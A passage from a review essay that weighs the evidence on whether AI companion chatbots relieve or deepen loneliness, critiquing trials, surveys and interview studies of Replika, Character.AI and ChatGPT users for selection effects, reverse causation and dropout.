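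The team also interviewed 18 users of companion apps. One woman told them, "I feel like Replika is enough for me", and said she no longer saw the need for a circle of friends. When she tried to put human company first, she ended up alone in bed, chatting with Replika. A man rehearsed a conversation with a friend by talking to a fictional character who resembled her, and found it helped. In *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, a news item about the study from the Finnish research institute HIIT, co-author Talayeh Aledavood argues that effortless support makes human relationships seem more demanding, until "people stop reaching out". The woman's account fits this argument. But with only 18 interviewees, recruited mainly from online companion communities, we can't tell how common her experience is.

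The paper states that an observational study of this kind cannot establish true causality, although HIIT calls the work "one of the first causal, long-term examinations" of AI companions.

### Imagined chats and guessed hypotheses

The most direct claim that chatbots improve one outcome and damage another comes from a paper by Shaphali Gupta, Sumit Saxena and Sonia Kataria in the journal Psychology & Marketing. Petrova (2026) describes their two experiments in *Emotionally intelligent AI chatbots improve mental health but destroy real-world social ties*. In the first, 167 students imagined feeling lonely and read about a chat with either a highly empathetic bot or a more generic one. Those who read about the empathetic bot expected better psychological well-being and worse social well-being, and a feeling of closeness to the bot accounted for both. In the second, with 350 students, both effects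 were larger when students imagined the bot sitting beside them in augmented reality, which overlays digital images on a view of the real room.

The students in these experiments predicted how they would feel, and people can be wrong about that. The experiments did not track actual changes in mental health or friendships. The results are therefore good evidence that students think closeness to a chatbot competes with closeness to friends, but very weak evidence that it does. The researchers also found online comments from Replika users who said they had neglected their friends.

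The experiments were also open to demand effects, which occur when participants work out what researchers expect and answer accordingly. A student who reads about a very understanding bot and then rates their ties to friends and community can probably guess the hypothesis. Zhao and colleagues tried to limit this by having their comparison group give up AI too, for one day. Their results suggest that they partly succeeded, because participants who wanted to please the researchers would probably have reported better moods as well as less loneliness.

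The follow-up two weeks later is less reassuring. People who had given up AI for two weeks reported now spending much less time on it than the comparison group did, by 0.43 standard deviations. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups did not differ significantly in messages sent or time spent. The records are imprecise and leave out other assistants, so the participants may have been right. If they exaggerated how much they had cut back, though, they may also have exaggerated the drop in loneliness, which they reported in the same survey.

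### Does "helps now, harms later" fit the evidence?

A popular explanation for the conflicting results is that chatbots comfort people in the moment but make them lonelier over time. Dunn holds a cautious version of this view. Some of her earlier work found that people feel connected right after talking to a chatbot, but she told the Association for Psychological Science that this doesn't make chatbots "great over the long term".

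She is right that relief after a chat does not rule out later harm. But the evidence for relief and for harm comes mostly from different studies, with different people and products. The fifteen-minute experiments had paid volunteers talk to a purpose-built companion. In any given survey, most of Folk and Dunn's participants did not use chatbots socially, and those who did might have been asking ChatGPT for advice, such as whether to change jobs. These differences could explain the conflicting results even if the effects of chatting did not change over time.

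A proper test would measure both short-term relief and lasting loneliness in the same people, but few studies have done so. People felt better after chatting in both the week-long experiment by De Freitas and his co-authors and Li's two-week trial, but the relief did not build into a lasting advantage over the comparison groups. The results from Kirk and colleagues come closest to showing both early help and later harm. Relationship-seeking chatbots improved people's mood, but this effect faded over the month and the chatbots brought no lasting benefit. Participants who had emotional conversations with the AI had relatively worse emotional well-being. Together, these studies better support the view that chatbots help at first and do little later than the view that they cause later harm.

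Longer studies do not consistently show more harm than shorter ones, as we would expect if time were the main explanation. The trial with word games found no harm after three weeks and the French trial found some after four, yet the severely lonely Chinese students were still doing better with Replika after five months. Zhang and colleagues followed Character.AI users for about a year and found no significant direct link between early engagement and later well-being once they accounted for continued engagement, so there was no sign of a delayed effect in people who had stopped. The difference between momentary and lasting outcomes explains why a fifteen-minute experiment cannot refute a year-long survey, but not why studies of similar length disagree.

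## Amount of use: does heavy use harm people, or do lonely people use more?

Heavy users of chatbots tend to be lonelier than light users, but this doesn't show that chatbots made them lonely. Suppose a town has 500 lonely people, who score 60 on a loneliness questionnaire, and 500 others, who score 40. An AI companion comes on the market, and 40% of the lonely people start using it, compared with 10% of the others. It lowers every user's loneliness by 2 points. A researcher who then surveyed the town would find this:

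| Group | Users | Users' average loneliness | Non-users | Non-users' average loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely people | 200 | 58 | 300 | 60 |
| Others | 50 | 38 | 450 | 40 |
| Whole town | 250 | 54 | 750 | 48 |

Users are 2 points less lonely than non-users within each group, but 6 points lonelier in the town as a whole, because most of them come from the lonely group. Before the companion existed, its future users averaged 56 points and everyone else 48. The companion closed 2 points of that gap:

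observed difference = existing difference + effect of the companion = 8 − 2 = 6

Selection can distort a comparison between heavy and light users in the same way. If the lonely users chat for an hour a day and the other users for ten minutes, the heavy users will average 58 points of loneliness and the light users 38. Fifty extra minutes a day would seem to add 20 points, although extra minutes have no effect in this town.

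A researcher who had measured everyone's loneliness before the launch could compare people who started out equally lonely, and would find the true 2-point benefit. But this would not account for reverse causation, in which changes in loneliness cause changes in use. For example, a break-up after the launch might lead someone to use a chatbot more. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn found signs that isolation predicts later chatbot use and that chatbot use predicts later isolation, so each may affect the other.

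### A trial in which people chose how much to chat

A trial by researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI provides evidence about heavy use, although it did not assign anyone to use a chatbot heavily. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT in one of nine ways for four weeks. Each way combined one of three kinds of chatbot (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended), and had about 109 people. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use (signs of compulsive or unhealthy use).

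The nine groups did not differ significantly on any of the four outcomes. However, Fang and colleagues found "consistently worse outcomes" among people who chose to use the chatbot more, whichever group they were in.

The ChatGPT trial randomly assigned participants to voice or text but let them decide how long to talk, so its link between heavy use and worse outcomes is no better protected from selection than a survey result. Suppose doctors give headache patients painkillers in either a red box or a blue box, chosen by coin toss, and let them take as many as they like. The coin toss makes the red-box and blue-box patients similar, but it doesn't do the same for patients who take six pills a day and those who take one. The six-pill patients will probably have worse headaches. Overusing painkillers can cause headaches, but the comparison would look much the same if it couldn't, because people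 with worse headaches take more pills.

The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the nine groups could have finished equal because ChatGPT helped them all equally, harmed them all equally or had no effect. Such a group would also have helped answer the question about heavy use. Fang and colleagues report that people who trusted the chatbot and felt socially drawn to it were more dependent on it. Comparing people inclined to trust a chatbot, those with and without one, would have shown how a month of ChatGPT affects them.

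"Heavy" use in this trial was also fairly light by the standards of companion apps. Average use ranged from 4.35 to 6.16 minutes a day, depending on the kind of chatbot. Even the higher average adds up to less than three hours over the whole month. Individual use varied, but the trial provides little evidence about people who chat for several hours a day.

### How the trial's abstract changed

The abstract of this trial has changed. In the March 2025 version, Fang and colleagues wrote that voice chatbots at first seemed better than text for loneliness and dependence, but that this advantage shrank at high levels of use, especially with the neutral voice. They also wrote that personal conversations slightly increased loneliness, and that non-personal ones were associated with greater dependence among heavy users. The revised abstract omits these findings and reports no significant effects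 of the conditions. Both versions report that heavier users did worse, but the revised one says explicitly that their extra use was voluntary. An article that cites this trial as evidence that voice chatbots relieve loneliness is probably relying on the old abstract.

The apparent advantage of voice may have come from how the researchers adjusted for time spent. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), reports that voice was associated with better well-being "when controlling for usage duration", which means comparing voice users with text users who spent the same amount of time. This adjustment can undo the benefit of random assignment, even though it seems to make the comparison fairer.

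Comparing only people who talk for the same amount of time can make voice appear to reduce loneliness even if it has no effect. For example, if voice makes everyone talk for two minutes a day longer than they would by text, people who talk for six minutes by voice would have talked for only four by text. If lonelier people tend to talk longer, these voice users were less lonely from the start than the text users who talk for six minutes. A two-minute difference is realistic, given the range of averages in the trial. It is safer to compare everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text, however long they talked.

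### The heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode

Phang and colleagues also studied people who were using ChatGPT of their own accord. On multiple days starting in late 2024, they identified the 1,000 people who had sent the most messages that day in Advanced Voice Mode, a feature for speaking with ChatGPT in real time. Anyone identified this way stayed in the heavy-use group for the rest of the study. They compared this group with other, randomly chosen users of the voice mode.

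To protect privacy, the researchers used software instead of people to label more than 3 million conversations for emotional signs, such as a user seeking support or expressing affection. These signs were generally more common among the heavy users. Most people in both groups used ChatGPT in fairly neutral or practical ways, and a small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations.

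The researchers also received 4,076 responses to a short survey, 1,743 of them from heavy users. Heavy users were slightly more likely than other users to think of ChatGPT as a friend, to find it more comfortable than talking to people face to face, and to feel distressed when its voice or personality changed. Only a minority in either group saw it as a friend or preferred it to talking face to face. Respondents volunteered by answering a pop-up on the ChatGPT website, but voice mode was initially available only on phones, so the survey may have missed many typical voice users.

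Phang and colleagues describe heavy use as a correlate of dependence, and their data don't support a stronger claim. Someone who talked to ChatGPT for hours on one terrible night would count as a heavy user for the rest of the study, and their conversations might well be emotional. The study is more useful for showing how uneven emotional use is across users. In a trial of 981 people, the heaviest-using tenth is only 98 people, and a serious effect on a few of them would barely change the average.

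### A year with Character.AI

Character.AI users are a better population for studying companions. Zhang and colleagues required participants to have used it for over a month and talked to at least three of its characters. Half had used it for more than a year. Of the 439 who answered again a year later, 108 had stopped using chatbots.

The study's main measure of use was "interaction intensity", which combines seven questions. Only one is about minutes per day. Others are about whether people chat as part of their routine, are proud of using chatbots, and would be sorry to lose them. A high score could therefore mean long hours, strong attachment, or both. The outcome was a six-question measure of well-being covering life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, support and belonging.

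The direct link between intensity at the first survey and well-being a year later, which was not significant, was −0.03 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.13 to 0.06, so a modest link in the harmful direction remains possible. The researchers did find an indirect link. People who scored one standard deviation higher on intensity at the first survey scored 0.42 higher at the second, and each standard deviation at the second survey went with 0.08 lower well-being. Multiplying the two gives the indirect link:

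0.42 × (−0.08) ≈ −0.03

A shift of 0.03 standard deviations is tiny. It moves a person from the middle of the group to about the 49th percentile. The researchers found similar links for sharing personal matters with chatbots and for using them as companions, at least when they judged companion use from people's own descriptions of the relationship.

They also tested displacement, the idea that time with AI replaces time with people. Each additional standard deviation of intensity at the second survey was associated with 0.17 less time in face-to-face company, and each additional standard deviation of face-to-face company was associated with 0.14 higher well-being. Multiplying the two gives an indirect link between intensity and well-being of about −0.02. After accounting for face-to-face company, the remaining link was no longer statistically significant.

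But current use, time with people and well-being were all measured in the second survey. A woman who became depressed that spring, stopped seeing her friends and chatted more would therefore fit the displacement model even if the chatbot had not affected her. The researchers also did not ask about time with people in the first survey, so they could not adjust for differences that already existed then.

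Zhang and colleagues tried to address the timing by simulating use between the surveys as a weighted mixture of the first and second measurements. The negative link between use and well-being remained, but it weakened as they gave more weight to the first survey. We would expect this if much of the link came from low well-being increasing use at the time of the second survey. The simulation can't replace a real measurement between the surveys, because it adds no new information about what people did during the year.

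### Who came back after a year

Only 37% of participants returned, mostly because about 60% of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific, the website through which the researchers had recruited them. Of the roughly 480 who were still active, about nine in ten took part again.

Those who left still differed from those who returned. The odds of returning were about 37% lower for each standard deviation increase in intensity at the first survey, and about 27% lower for each standard deviation increase in well-being. Happy heavy users were therefore especially likely to drop out, which could make heavy use look worse than it was. The researchers adjusted for this with a statistical correction that estimates each person's chance of returning from their earlier answers and their record on Prolific. It can account for happier people leaving more often, but not for everything that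 happened to them afterwards. For example, it would not account for people whose lives improved and who stopped doing paid surveys but kept enjoying their chatbots.

The same problem affects the raw averages. Satisfaction with life averaged 4.99 out of 7 among the 1,182 people in the first survey and 4.41 among the 439 in the second. Happier people were less likely to return for the second survey, so the lower average doesn't by itself show that satisfaction fell over a year of using Character.AI.

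The finding that heavy use tends to last and become more personal is more convincing. People who reported more intense use in the first survey were more likely to still be using chatbots a year later, and they later used them more for company and told them more about themselves. This makes it hard to separate the amount of use from its purpose. Someone who chats for two hours a day may differ from someone who chats for ten minutes in what they talk about and how attached they feel.

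### What happens when people stop

Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned ChatGPT users to give up AI for either two weeks or one day, which avoids both selection and reverse causation. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. Of those who finished the two weeks, 81% complied fully.

The reduction in loneliness was 0.10 standard deviations during the experiment and 0.16 two weeks after everyone could use AI again. The effect may not have grown, because the 95% intervals implied by the published p-values overlap (roughly 0.01 to 0.19, then 0.03 to 0.30) and only 442 of the 625 participants answered the later survey. Mood and general well-being still showed no significant change.

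If time with AI causes loneliness, people who normally use it more should benefit more from giving it up. Zhao and colleagues found no sign of this. They estimated that the effect changed by only 0.002 with each standard deviation of daily use. But the approximate interval for that estimate runs from −0.09 to 0.09, and the overall effect was only 0.10. The data are therefore consistent with an effect nearly twice as large in people whose daily use was one standard deviation above average. The experiment also excluded anyone who used ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day, so it could not compare heavy users with very light ones.

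Loneliness did fall more among people who had been using ChatGPT for longer. The fall grew by 0.11, roughly doubling, with each standard deviation of extra time since opening an account. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI gradually becomes part of people's routines, so giving it up changes more of their day. This is plausible, but they did not randomly assign when people opened their accounts. Early adopters may differ from later ones in age, work or interest in technology, and any of these could affect how they respond to two weeks without AI.

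Several features of the experiment could have exaggerated the benefit of stopping. Participants knew which group they were in. Those who completed the two weeks received a bonus of $80, compared with $5.71 for the one-day group, and a little extra money can make it easier to go out. By the end, 26% of the one-day group had dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group. If those who left the one-day group had full social lives, the people who stayed would make ordinary AI users look lonelier than they are. An analysis that adjusted for uneven dropout gave similar results, though it could adjust only for differences the researchers had measured.

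The sample size is another reason to expect the true effect to be smaller than the estimate. Zhao and colleagues planned the experiment to detect an effect of at least 0.3 standard deviations, three times the one they found. Repeated measurements allowed it to detect smaller effects than that, but when an experiment has a limited chance of detecting an effect, the estimates that reach significance tend to be too large.

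It is also unclear how far the results apply to AI companions. All participants had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded some of the people most attached to it. Relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations collected, and a fifth of participants had never used AI socially. A lonely person who gives up an AI companion loses a source of comfort that most of these participants were not using.

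### How AI could replace time with people

Many of the people in these studies spent too little time with AI for the simplest displacement argument, that time with AI replaces time with other people, to explain much. Someone who uses ChatGPT for five minutes a day still has almost as much time for other people.

Zhao and colleagues' participants described a different process. When asked how their social lives had changed during the two weeks, 19% mentioned seeking more contact with others, and 8% said they had turned to people for help or conversation they would otherwise have sought from AI. Some asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues. A question that takes ChatGPT thirty seconds to answer might have started a half-hour phone call with someone's mother. If this is how AI displaces human contact, how often people use it instead of contacting someone would matter more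 than how many minutes they spend on it.

The experiment gives this idea some support. Participants who gave up AI for two weeks reported more social interactions each day than the others, and the gap widened over time. Their working hours did not change significantly, so they don't seem to have made time for people by working less. The researchers estimated that extra time spent socialising in the first week accounted for a 0.025 reduction in loneliness at the end, and greater satisfaction with social life for a 0.054 reduction. These estimates came from separate analyses and may overlap, so they shouldn't be added together. The timing of the measurements is better than in the Character.AI study, because the researchers measured social life a week or more before the final loneliness score. Still, some people may have socialised more because their loneliness had already begun to lift. Also,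 42% of the participants who wrote about their social lives reported little or no change.

The French experiment provides stronger evidence that personal conversations with AI can reduce human contact. According to Osmonbekov, participants who talked with AI daily spent less time in person with friends and family, although they found the conversations pleasant. Before the experiment began, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (*Generative AI Use and Well-Being*, 2026) had hypothesized that AI crowds out human contact, so they did not invent the hypothesis to fit the results.

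In one of these experiments, people who started having personal conversations with AI saw less of others, and in the other, people who stopped using it saw more of them. Together, these results are much better evidence for displacement than the correlation among Character.AI users, but they don't show that everyone who uses AI loses human company. Someone with no friends nearby has few phone calls or dinners to lose, and neither experiment focused on such people.

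### What is known about the right dose

None of these trials randomly assigned people to different numbers of minutes.

| Trial | What chance decided | Amount of use |
|---|---|---|
| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | Replika or word games | Ten minutes a day for every Replika user |
| Fang and colleagues | Kind of chatbot and kind of conversation | Participants chose, and averaged about 4 to 6 minutes a day |
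| Fréget and colleagues | Daily personal conversations or life as usual | At least one conversation a day, of any length |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks or one day without AI | None for two weeks, or usual use after one day |

The "dose" in the title of Kirk and colleagues' paper is how strongly a chatbot seeks a relationship with the user, not how much time the user spends with it.

The trials in the table can show whether some use is better or worse than none, or than another activity. To learn whether an hour of chatting is worse than ten minutes, researchers would have to assign some people to an hour and others to ten minutes. Comparing participants who chose to chat for an hour with those who chose ten minutes has the same problem as in the imaginary town.

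There is a partial way around this. In the French experiment, participants counted the days on which they had personal conversations with AI, and Fréget and colleagues planned to compare these counts between the two groups. Suppose that being in the AI group raised the count from 4 days to 16 and raised loneliness by 0.06 standard deviations. Dividing one by the other gives an effect per extra day:

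0.06 / (16 − 4) = 0.005 standard deviations

Economists call this an instrumental variable estimate. It uses only the difference in days of conversation that random assignment created, so it avoids comparing people who chose different amounts of use. It assumes that the assignment affected loneliness only through those extra days, which would be false if being told to confide in an AI itself made people feel lonely. The estimate is also a single average, so it cannot show whether the first few conversations help and later ones harm.

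A companion could be harmless at ten minutes a day and harmful at three hours, in which case a reassuring trial and a worrying survey of heavy users would both be right. Ten minutes a day with Replika for 21 days adds up to three and a half hours. The Character.AI survey had an answer option for people who chatted for more than three hours a day, and they would pass that total on the second day. However, the French results suggest that even light use can be harmful, because Fréget and colleagues asked for only one conversation a day and still found harm on average.

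A six-month study of ChatGPT users, *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* (2025), calls for research to identify healthy thresholds of use. The evidence here does not establish such a threshold. Heavy use is a reasonable warning sign that someone may be lonely or dependent on a chatbot, but it is unclear how much better they would feel if they used it less.

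## Which users benefit and which fare worse

The same amount of chatbot use may help one person and harm another, and researchers have made opposite predictions about people with few friends. Some expect these people to benefit most, because a chatbot gives them company they would otherwise lack (the social compensation hypothesis). Others expect them to fare worst, because the chatbot replaces the little human contact they have, while well-connected people use it to supplement theirs.

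Both predictions are reasonable. Someone who speaks to two friends a week has less contact to lose than someone who speaks to fifteen, but losing one of two friends probably hurts more than losing one of fifteen.

*Can't help falling in love… with a bot?*, an analysis of YouTube comments, offers some support for compensation. The commenters who defended AI companionship most thoughtfully often described relationships they felt unable to leave safely, a lifetime of exclusion they linked to being neurodivergent, or isolation after migrating. For some of them, the realistic alternative to a chatbot may be no company at all, and chatbots have done best when compared with that. The researchers could not verify these accounts.

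Research on the early internet offers a precedent for the opposite prediction, as SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026) recounts. In 1998, the psychologist Robert Kraut and his colleagues found small increases in loneliness and depression among new internet users. These had largely faded when the team followed up with the same households. But in a second, larger sample, internet use predicted better outcomes for extraverts and people with plenty of social support, and worse outcomes for introverts and people with little. Kraut's team called this a "rich-get-richer" model. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a lonely person in a 1990s chat room could meet other people there.

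### Companionship on Character.AI

Kraut later co-wrote *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey that bears directly on the two predictions. The team questioned 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also donated chat histories. It measured well-being with the same six questions as in its year-long study, so loneliness made up only a sixth of the score.

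The researchers identified companionship in three ways. They asked people for their main reason for using chatbots, had GPT-4o classify people's descriptions of their favourite chatbot, and used AI models to summarise and classify the donated conversations.

| Sign of companionship | How common it was | Difference in well-being, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Main reason for using chatbots | 11.8% of users | −0.48 (−0.70 to −0.25) |
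| Words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" in the description | 51.0% of users | −0.32 (−0.47 to −0.17) |
| Share of donated conversations | 92.9% of donors had at least one | −0.27 (−0.46 to −0.09) for each standard deviation |

Among people who used chatbots equally intensively, using them for companionship was associated with lower well-being on every measure. The gap of 0.48 points is large, about the same as the gap between users whose numbers of close friends and relatives differed by one standard deviation. The conversations are harder to interpret than the survey answers because Character.AI is a site for role-play, and a user who writes a love scene may be writing fiction.

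Some of the gap probably reflects who seeks companionship. When the researchers adjusted for the size of people's social networks, but not for how intensively they used chatbots, the gap on the first measure fell to 0.22 points, with an interval that barely excludes zero. Leaving out intensity may explain part of the drop.

People with smaller social networks were more likely to give companionship as their main reason, but only by about three percentage points for each standard deviation in network size. Single people were about five points less likely than people in relationships to give this reason, contrary to the stereotype of the companion user.

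### Does a small network change the result?

The two predictions differ on whether companionship goes with a bigger or smaller loss of well-being among people with small networks. Zhang and colleagues did not find an interaction between companionship and network size. They estimated that the well-being gap shifted by 0.07 points for each standard deviation of network size, with an interval from −0.14 to 0.28.

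The survey paper also reports an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is too small to matter, and concludes that there was no meaningful interaction between companionship use and network size. The test set 0.10 as the smallest effect of interest, but the published interval includes both −0.14 and 0.28, so the test presumably used a different scale. If the true interaction were 0.28, companionship would go with a loss of 0.50 points among people with small networks and almost no loss among people with large ones. If it were −0.14, the losses would be 0.08 and 0.36 points. The survey therefore neither supports nor rules out either prediction. This uncertainty isn't surprising, because only about 130 people gave companionship as their main reason.

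A university summary gave a different impression. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), intense chatbot use among people with smaller networks went with poor well-being, especially when they mainly wanted companionship. The paper's main regressions do not test that three-way combination, and the one that combines intensity with network size points the other way:

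difference in well-being = 0.25 × intensity + 0.51 × network − 0.11 × intensity × network

Here intensity and network size are in standard deviations above or below average. Putting in values of 1 and −1 gives these differences from an average user, in points:

| | Low intensity | High intensity | High minus low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | −0.87 | −0.15 | +0.72 |
| Large network | +0.37 | +0.65 | +0.28 |

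People with small social networks had lower well-being, but among them intense users did better than light users, and this gap was larger than among well-connected people. Zhang and colleagues interpret the negative interaction as a sign that heavy chatbot use may weaken the benefit of having friends. It could equally mean that isolated people benefit more from heavy use. Both explanations could also be wrong, because the intensity score includes pride in using chatbots, and happier people may be more inclined to feel proud.

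### Telling a chatbot personal things

Willingness to share personal matters made a clearer difference. Among people who used chatbots mainly for other reasons, each standard deviation of willingness went with well-being 0.08 points higher. Among those who mainly wanted companionship, the interaction of −0.38 reverses the link:

0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30 points

This contrasts with human relationships, where people who open up tend to do better. But the interaction was statistically significant only when the researchers used people's stated main reason. When they used people's descriptions of the chatbot, the interaction was −0.11, with an interval that includes zero. Their model for the donated conversations did not produce an estimate.

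Of the donated conversations with highly personal content, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts. People in such distress already have low well-being and have more to disclose, which could also explain why disclosure is linked to low well-being, even if the chatbot does no harm.

### What a one-time survey can show about moderators

A one-time survey can show that the link between chatbot use and well-being is stronger in one group than in another, but not that the chatbot affects the groups differently. Suppose a companion app has no effect on anyone. Sociable people usually score 6 for well-being and open the app only during bad spells, when they score 5. Isolated people usually score 4 and open it in good times and bad, so the users among them also average 4. A survey would find that users score one point lower than non-users among sociable people, and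 the same as non-users among isolated people. This difference comes from what prompts each group to open the app, but it would look as if companions harm only sociable people.

Zhang and colleagues also surveyed only Character.AI users. Their data can be used to compare isolated people who use the site for companionship with those who use it for entertainment, but can't show whether either group would be better off without the site.

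### Why lonely people seem to do better in experiments

Experimental results look more favourable to the compensation hypothesis. De Freitas and colleagues reported that the loneliest people gained most from fifteen minutes of chatting, although regression to the mean could produce that pattern. The severely lonely Chinese students improved more with Replika than with standard support. Trials of mental health chatbots also tend to find larger effects in people with clinical symptoms.

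These studies differ from the Character.AI survey in almost every way. The fifteen-minute experiments recorded how paid volunteers felt right after a chat, whereas the survey asked about life in general and covered people who had chosen to use a role-play site, most of whom had started months earlier. The symptom trials tested chatbots designed for mental health rather than companionship.

The studies also make different comparisons. An experiment can compare lonely people who have a chatbot with lonely people who don't, whereas the survey compared companionship users with other users. A lonely man could therefore feel better after every chat and still have lower well-being than the average Character.AI user, because he was lonelier to begin with. To find out who benefits in the long run, researchers would have to randomly assign both isolated and well-connected people to use a companion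 for months, with comparison groups for each. The French trial, with 12,365 participants, should allow a rough version of that comparison over four weeks.

### The argument that companions deepen inequality

*How AI companions could deepen social inequality* (Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan, Nature Human Behaviour, September 2026) applies the rich-get-richer idea to chatbots. As SmarterArticles describes it, the paper offers a framework based on existing evidence and reports no new experiment. It argues that people with strong social ties use companions to supplement human company, for example by rehearsing a difficult conversation, while isolated people use them to replace it. According to the paper, isolated users then lose social skills through lack of practice ("social deskilling"), and the gap between the two groups widens. The paper also blames weak regulation and calls for measures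 such as crisis protocols and limits on manipulative design.

Some data support the first step, since people with smaller social networks are somewhat more likely to seek companionship on Character.AI. There is less evidence that well-connected people mainly use AI companions to improve their human relationships, beyond cases such as the man who practised for a conversation with a friend.

The weakest step is deskilling, the claim that using AI erodes people's social skills. The French trial and the experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI reduces people's contact with others, but not that it makes them less socially skilled. Someone who has dinner with friends three times a week instead of four may be just as good at conversation. To test deskilling, researchers would need to measure social skill before and after months of use, for instance by having strangers rate a conversation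 with each participant.

Companions could widen the loneliness gap between isolated and well-connected people even if they affect every user equally. Suppose that 30% of isolated people and 10% of well-connected people use a companion, and that every user becomes 2 points lonelier. Average loneliness rises by 0.6 points in the isolated group and 0.2 in the other, so the gap grows by 0.4. If every user instead becomes 2 points less lonely, the gap shrinks by 0.4. Higher use among isolated people would therefore widen the gap only if companions make their users lonelier on average, and studies disagree about whether they do.

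### Sorting users into types

People differ in several ways at once, so some researchers sort users into types instead of studying one trait at a time. Sahandi and Banks (2026) did this in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, using survey data from 467 British and American adults who chatted with AI for social purposes. Three quarters of them named a general-purpose assistant as their companion.

The researchers used latent profile analysis, a method that treats a sample as a mixture of hidden groups, each with its own typical scores. A computer estimates these scores and the probability that each person belongs to each group. Researchers repeat this with different numbers of groups and choose the number that best describes the data without adding unnecessary groups.

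Sahandi and Banks identified five profiles of users from five measures: how much people used the AI for practical ends, how enriching they found the exchange, how in tune with the AI they felt, how far they believed it could have experiences, and how much they felt it was part of themselves. The profiles ranged from people who treated the AI as a useful object to people who had an intimate bond with it. Some people had a deep bond with the AI without believing that it had a mind.

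The profiles differed only weakly in loneliness, so how close someone feels to an AI is a poor guide to how lonely they are. The profiles differed strongly in relatedness need satisfaction, the sense that a relationship provides care, closeness and belonging. Some of that difference was to be expected, because the researchers had partly defined the profiles by how close people felt to the AI.

The five profiles also probably lie along a continuum rather than describing distinct kinds of people, as Sahandi and Banks conclude. Sorting adults by height, weight and shoe size would probably produce small, medium and large groups, with no natural boundary between them.

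The user types that researchers identify also depend on what they measure. Liu and colleagues, cited by Sahandi and Banks, sorted AI companion users into seven groups by usage, loneliness and problematic use. Two of the group names, "Fulfilled Dependent" and "Lonely Light", suggest that dependence and loneliness do not always go together.

Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 people from a Chinese-language online community who were in romantic relationships with AI. In *The AI Amplifier Effect*, they conclude that AI intensifies the emotional state a person already has, so its effects can be positive, neutral or negative depending on the user. They attribute this intensification partly to how little resistance the AI offers, since it is always available and demands nothing in return.

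Thirty long interviews can help researchers develop the theory that AI amplifies users' existing strengths and problems, but they are a poor way to test it. Everyone interviewed was still in a relationship with an AI, so the sample left out people who had quit because it made them miserable or because they had met someone. The theory can also fit any result if researchers work out a person's original state afterwards, because they can assume that anyone who did well had strengths for the AI to amplify and anyone who did badly had problems.

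A fairer test would measure users' emotional state before they start. If AI amplifies that state, unhappy users should get worse, happy ones should get better, and scores should spread out more in a chatbot group than in a randomly assigned comparison group. The prediction for unhappy users conflicts with the finding that the loneliest people gain most, at least over fifteen minutes. Researchers could test for amplification with data from existing trials by comparing the spread of scores as well as the averages. A wider spread in the chatbot group would not prove amplification, but its absence would cast serious doubt on the theory.

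### Age, attachment and mental illness

The randomised trials described so far recruited adults or university students. Surveys of younger teenagers, such as Common Sense Media's, measure how many use companions but not how the companions affect them. Evidence on older people is also thin and comes mainly from the one-time survey in Guangzhou and the New York pilot programme.

On Character.AI, older users scored higher on intensity of use, by roughly 0.2 standard deviations per decade of age. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for age but did not report whether the link between companionship and well-being changed with it, and only 6.8% of their participants were over 50.

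Attachment style is a person's stable tendency to feel secure, anxious or distant in close relationships. Someone who fears abandonment might benefit from an AI partner that never leaves, or might become dependent on it. Sahandi and Banks cite attachment style among the traits that change the effects of AI companions, but did not include it in the five measures behind their profiles. *Human 2.0?*, a review, describes a survey of AI friendship app users that covered a related trait, fear of social judgement. People who relied too heavily on the apps were lonelier and more afraid of being judged, yet felt the AI relationship did more for their well-being. Lonely, anxious people may therefore report the largest benefits and be at the greatest risk of dependence.

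Prior mental illness could explain much of the Character.AI pattern. Depression may lead someone to see few people, look for company online, tell a chatbot about their distress and score low on well-being. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, relationship status and how long people had used the site, but not for psychiatric history.

Some users also report real help. SmarterArticles describes a 2024 study by Bethanie Maples and colleagues of 1,006 students who used Replika, 90% of whom reported loneliness. Without being prompted, 30 of them said that Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts. Replika may have helped them, but suicidal thoughts often come and go, and the study had no comparison group to show how many would have recovered anyway.

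### Who counts as vulnerable

Headlines often warn that AI companions harm "vulnerable" users, but writers use this word for very different people. Stanford HAI uses it for people with small social networks who seek emotional support from AI. Uğuz (2026), in *Are AI Companions Creating A Novel Form of Discrimination?*, includes children, grieving people, socially isolated people, and people with psychological disorders or cognitive limitations. In Uğuz's view, these groups share a heightened tendency to form intense attachments, disclose intimate information or become over-reliant. If that tendency defines vulnerability, vulnerable people are more prone to over-reliance by definition, and no study could find otherwise.

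The choice of definition can reverse a result. Consider an imaginary trial with these participants:

| Participants | Number | Effect of the chatbot on loneliness |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely but not isolated | 100 | −3 points |
| Isolated but not lonely | 100 | +3 points |
| Lonely and isolated | 50 | 0 |

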